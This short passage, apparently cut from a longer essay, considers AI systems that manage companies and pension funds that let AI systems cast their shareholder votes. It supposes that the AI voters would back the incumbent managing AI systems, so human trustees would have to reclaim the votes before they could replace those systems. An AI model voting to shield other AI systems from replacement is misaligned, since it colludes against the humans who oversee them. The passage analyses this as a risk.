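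Their own votes might not be independent either. If pension funds let AI systems decide how to vote, and those systems normally supported existing managers, part of the 55 percent would usually support the managing systems too. The funds' human trustees would have to take back control of those votes before they could use them to help replace the managing systems.
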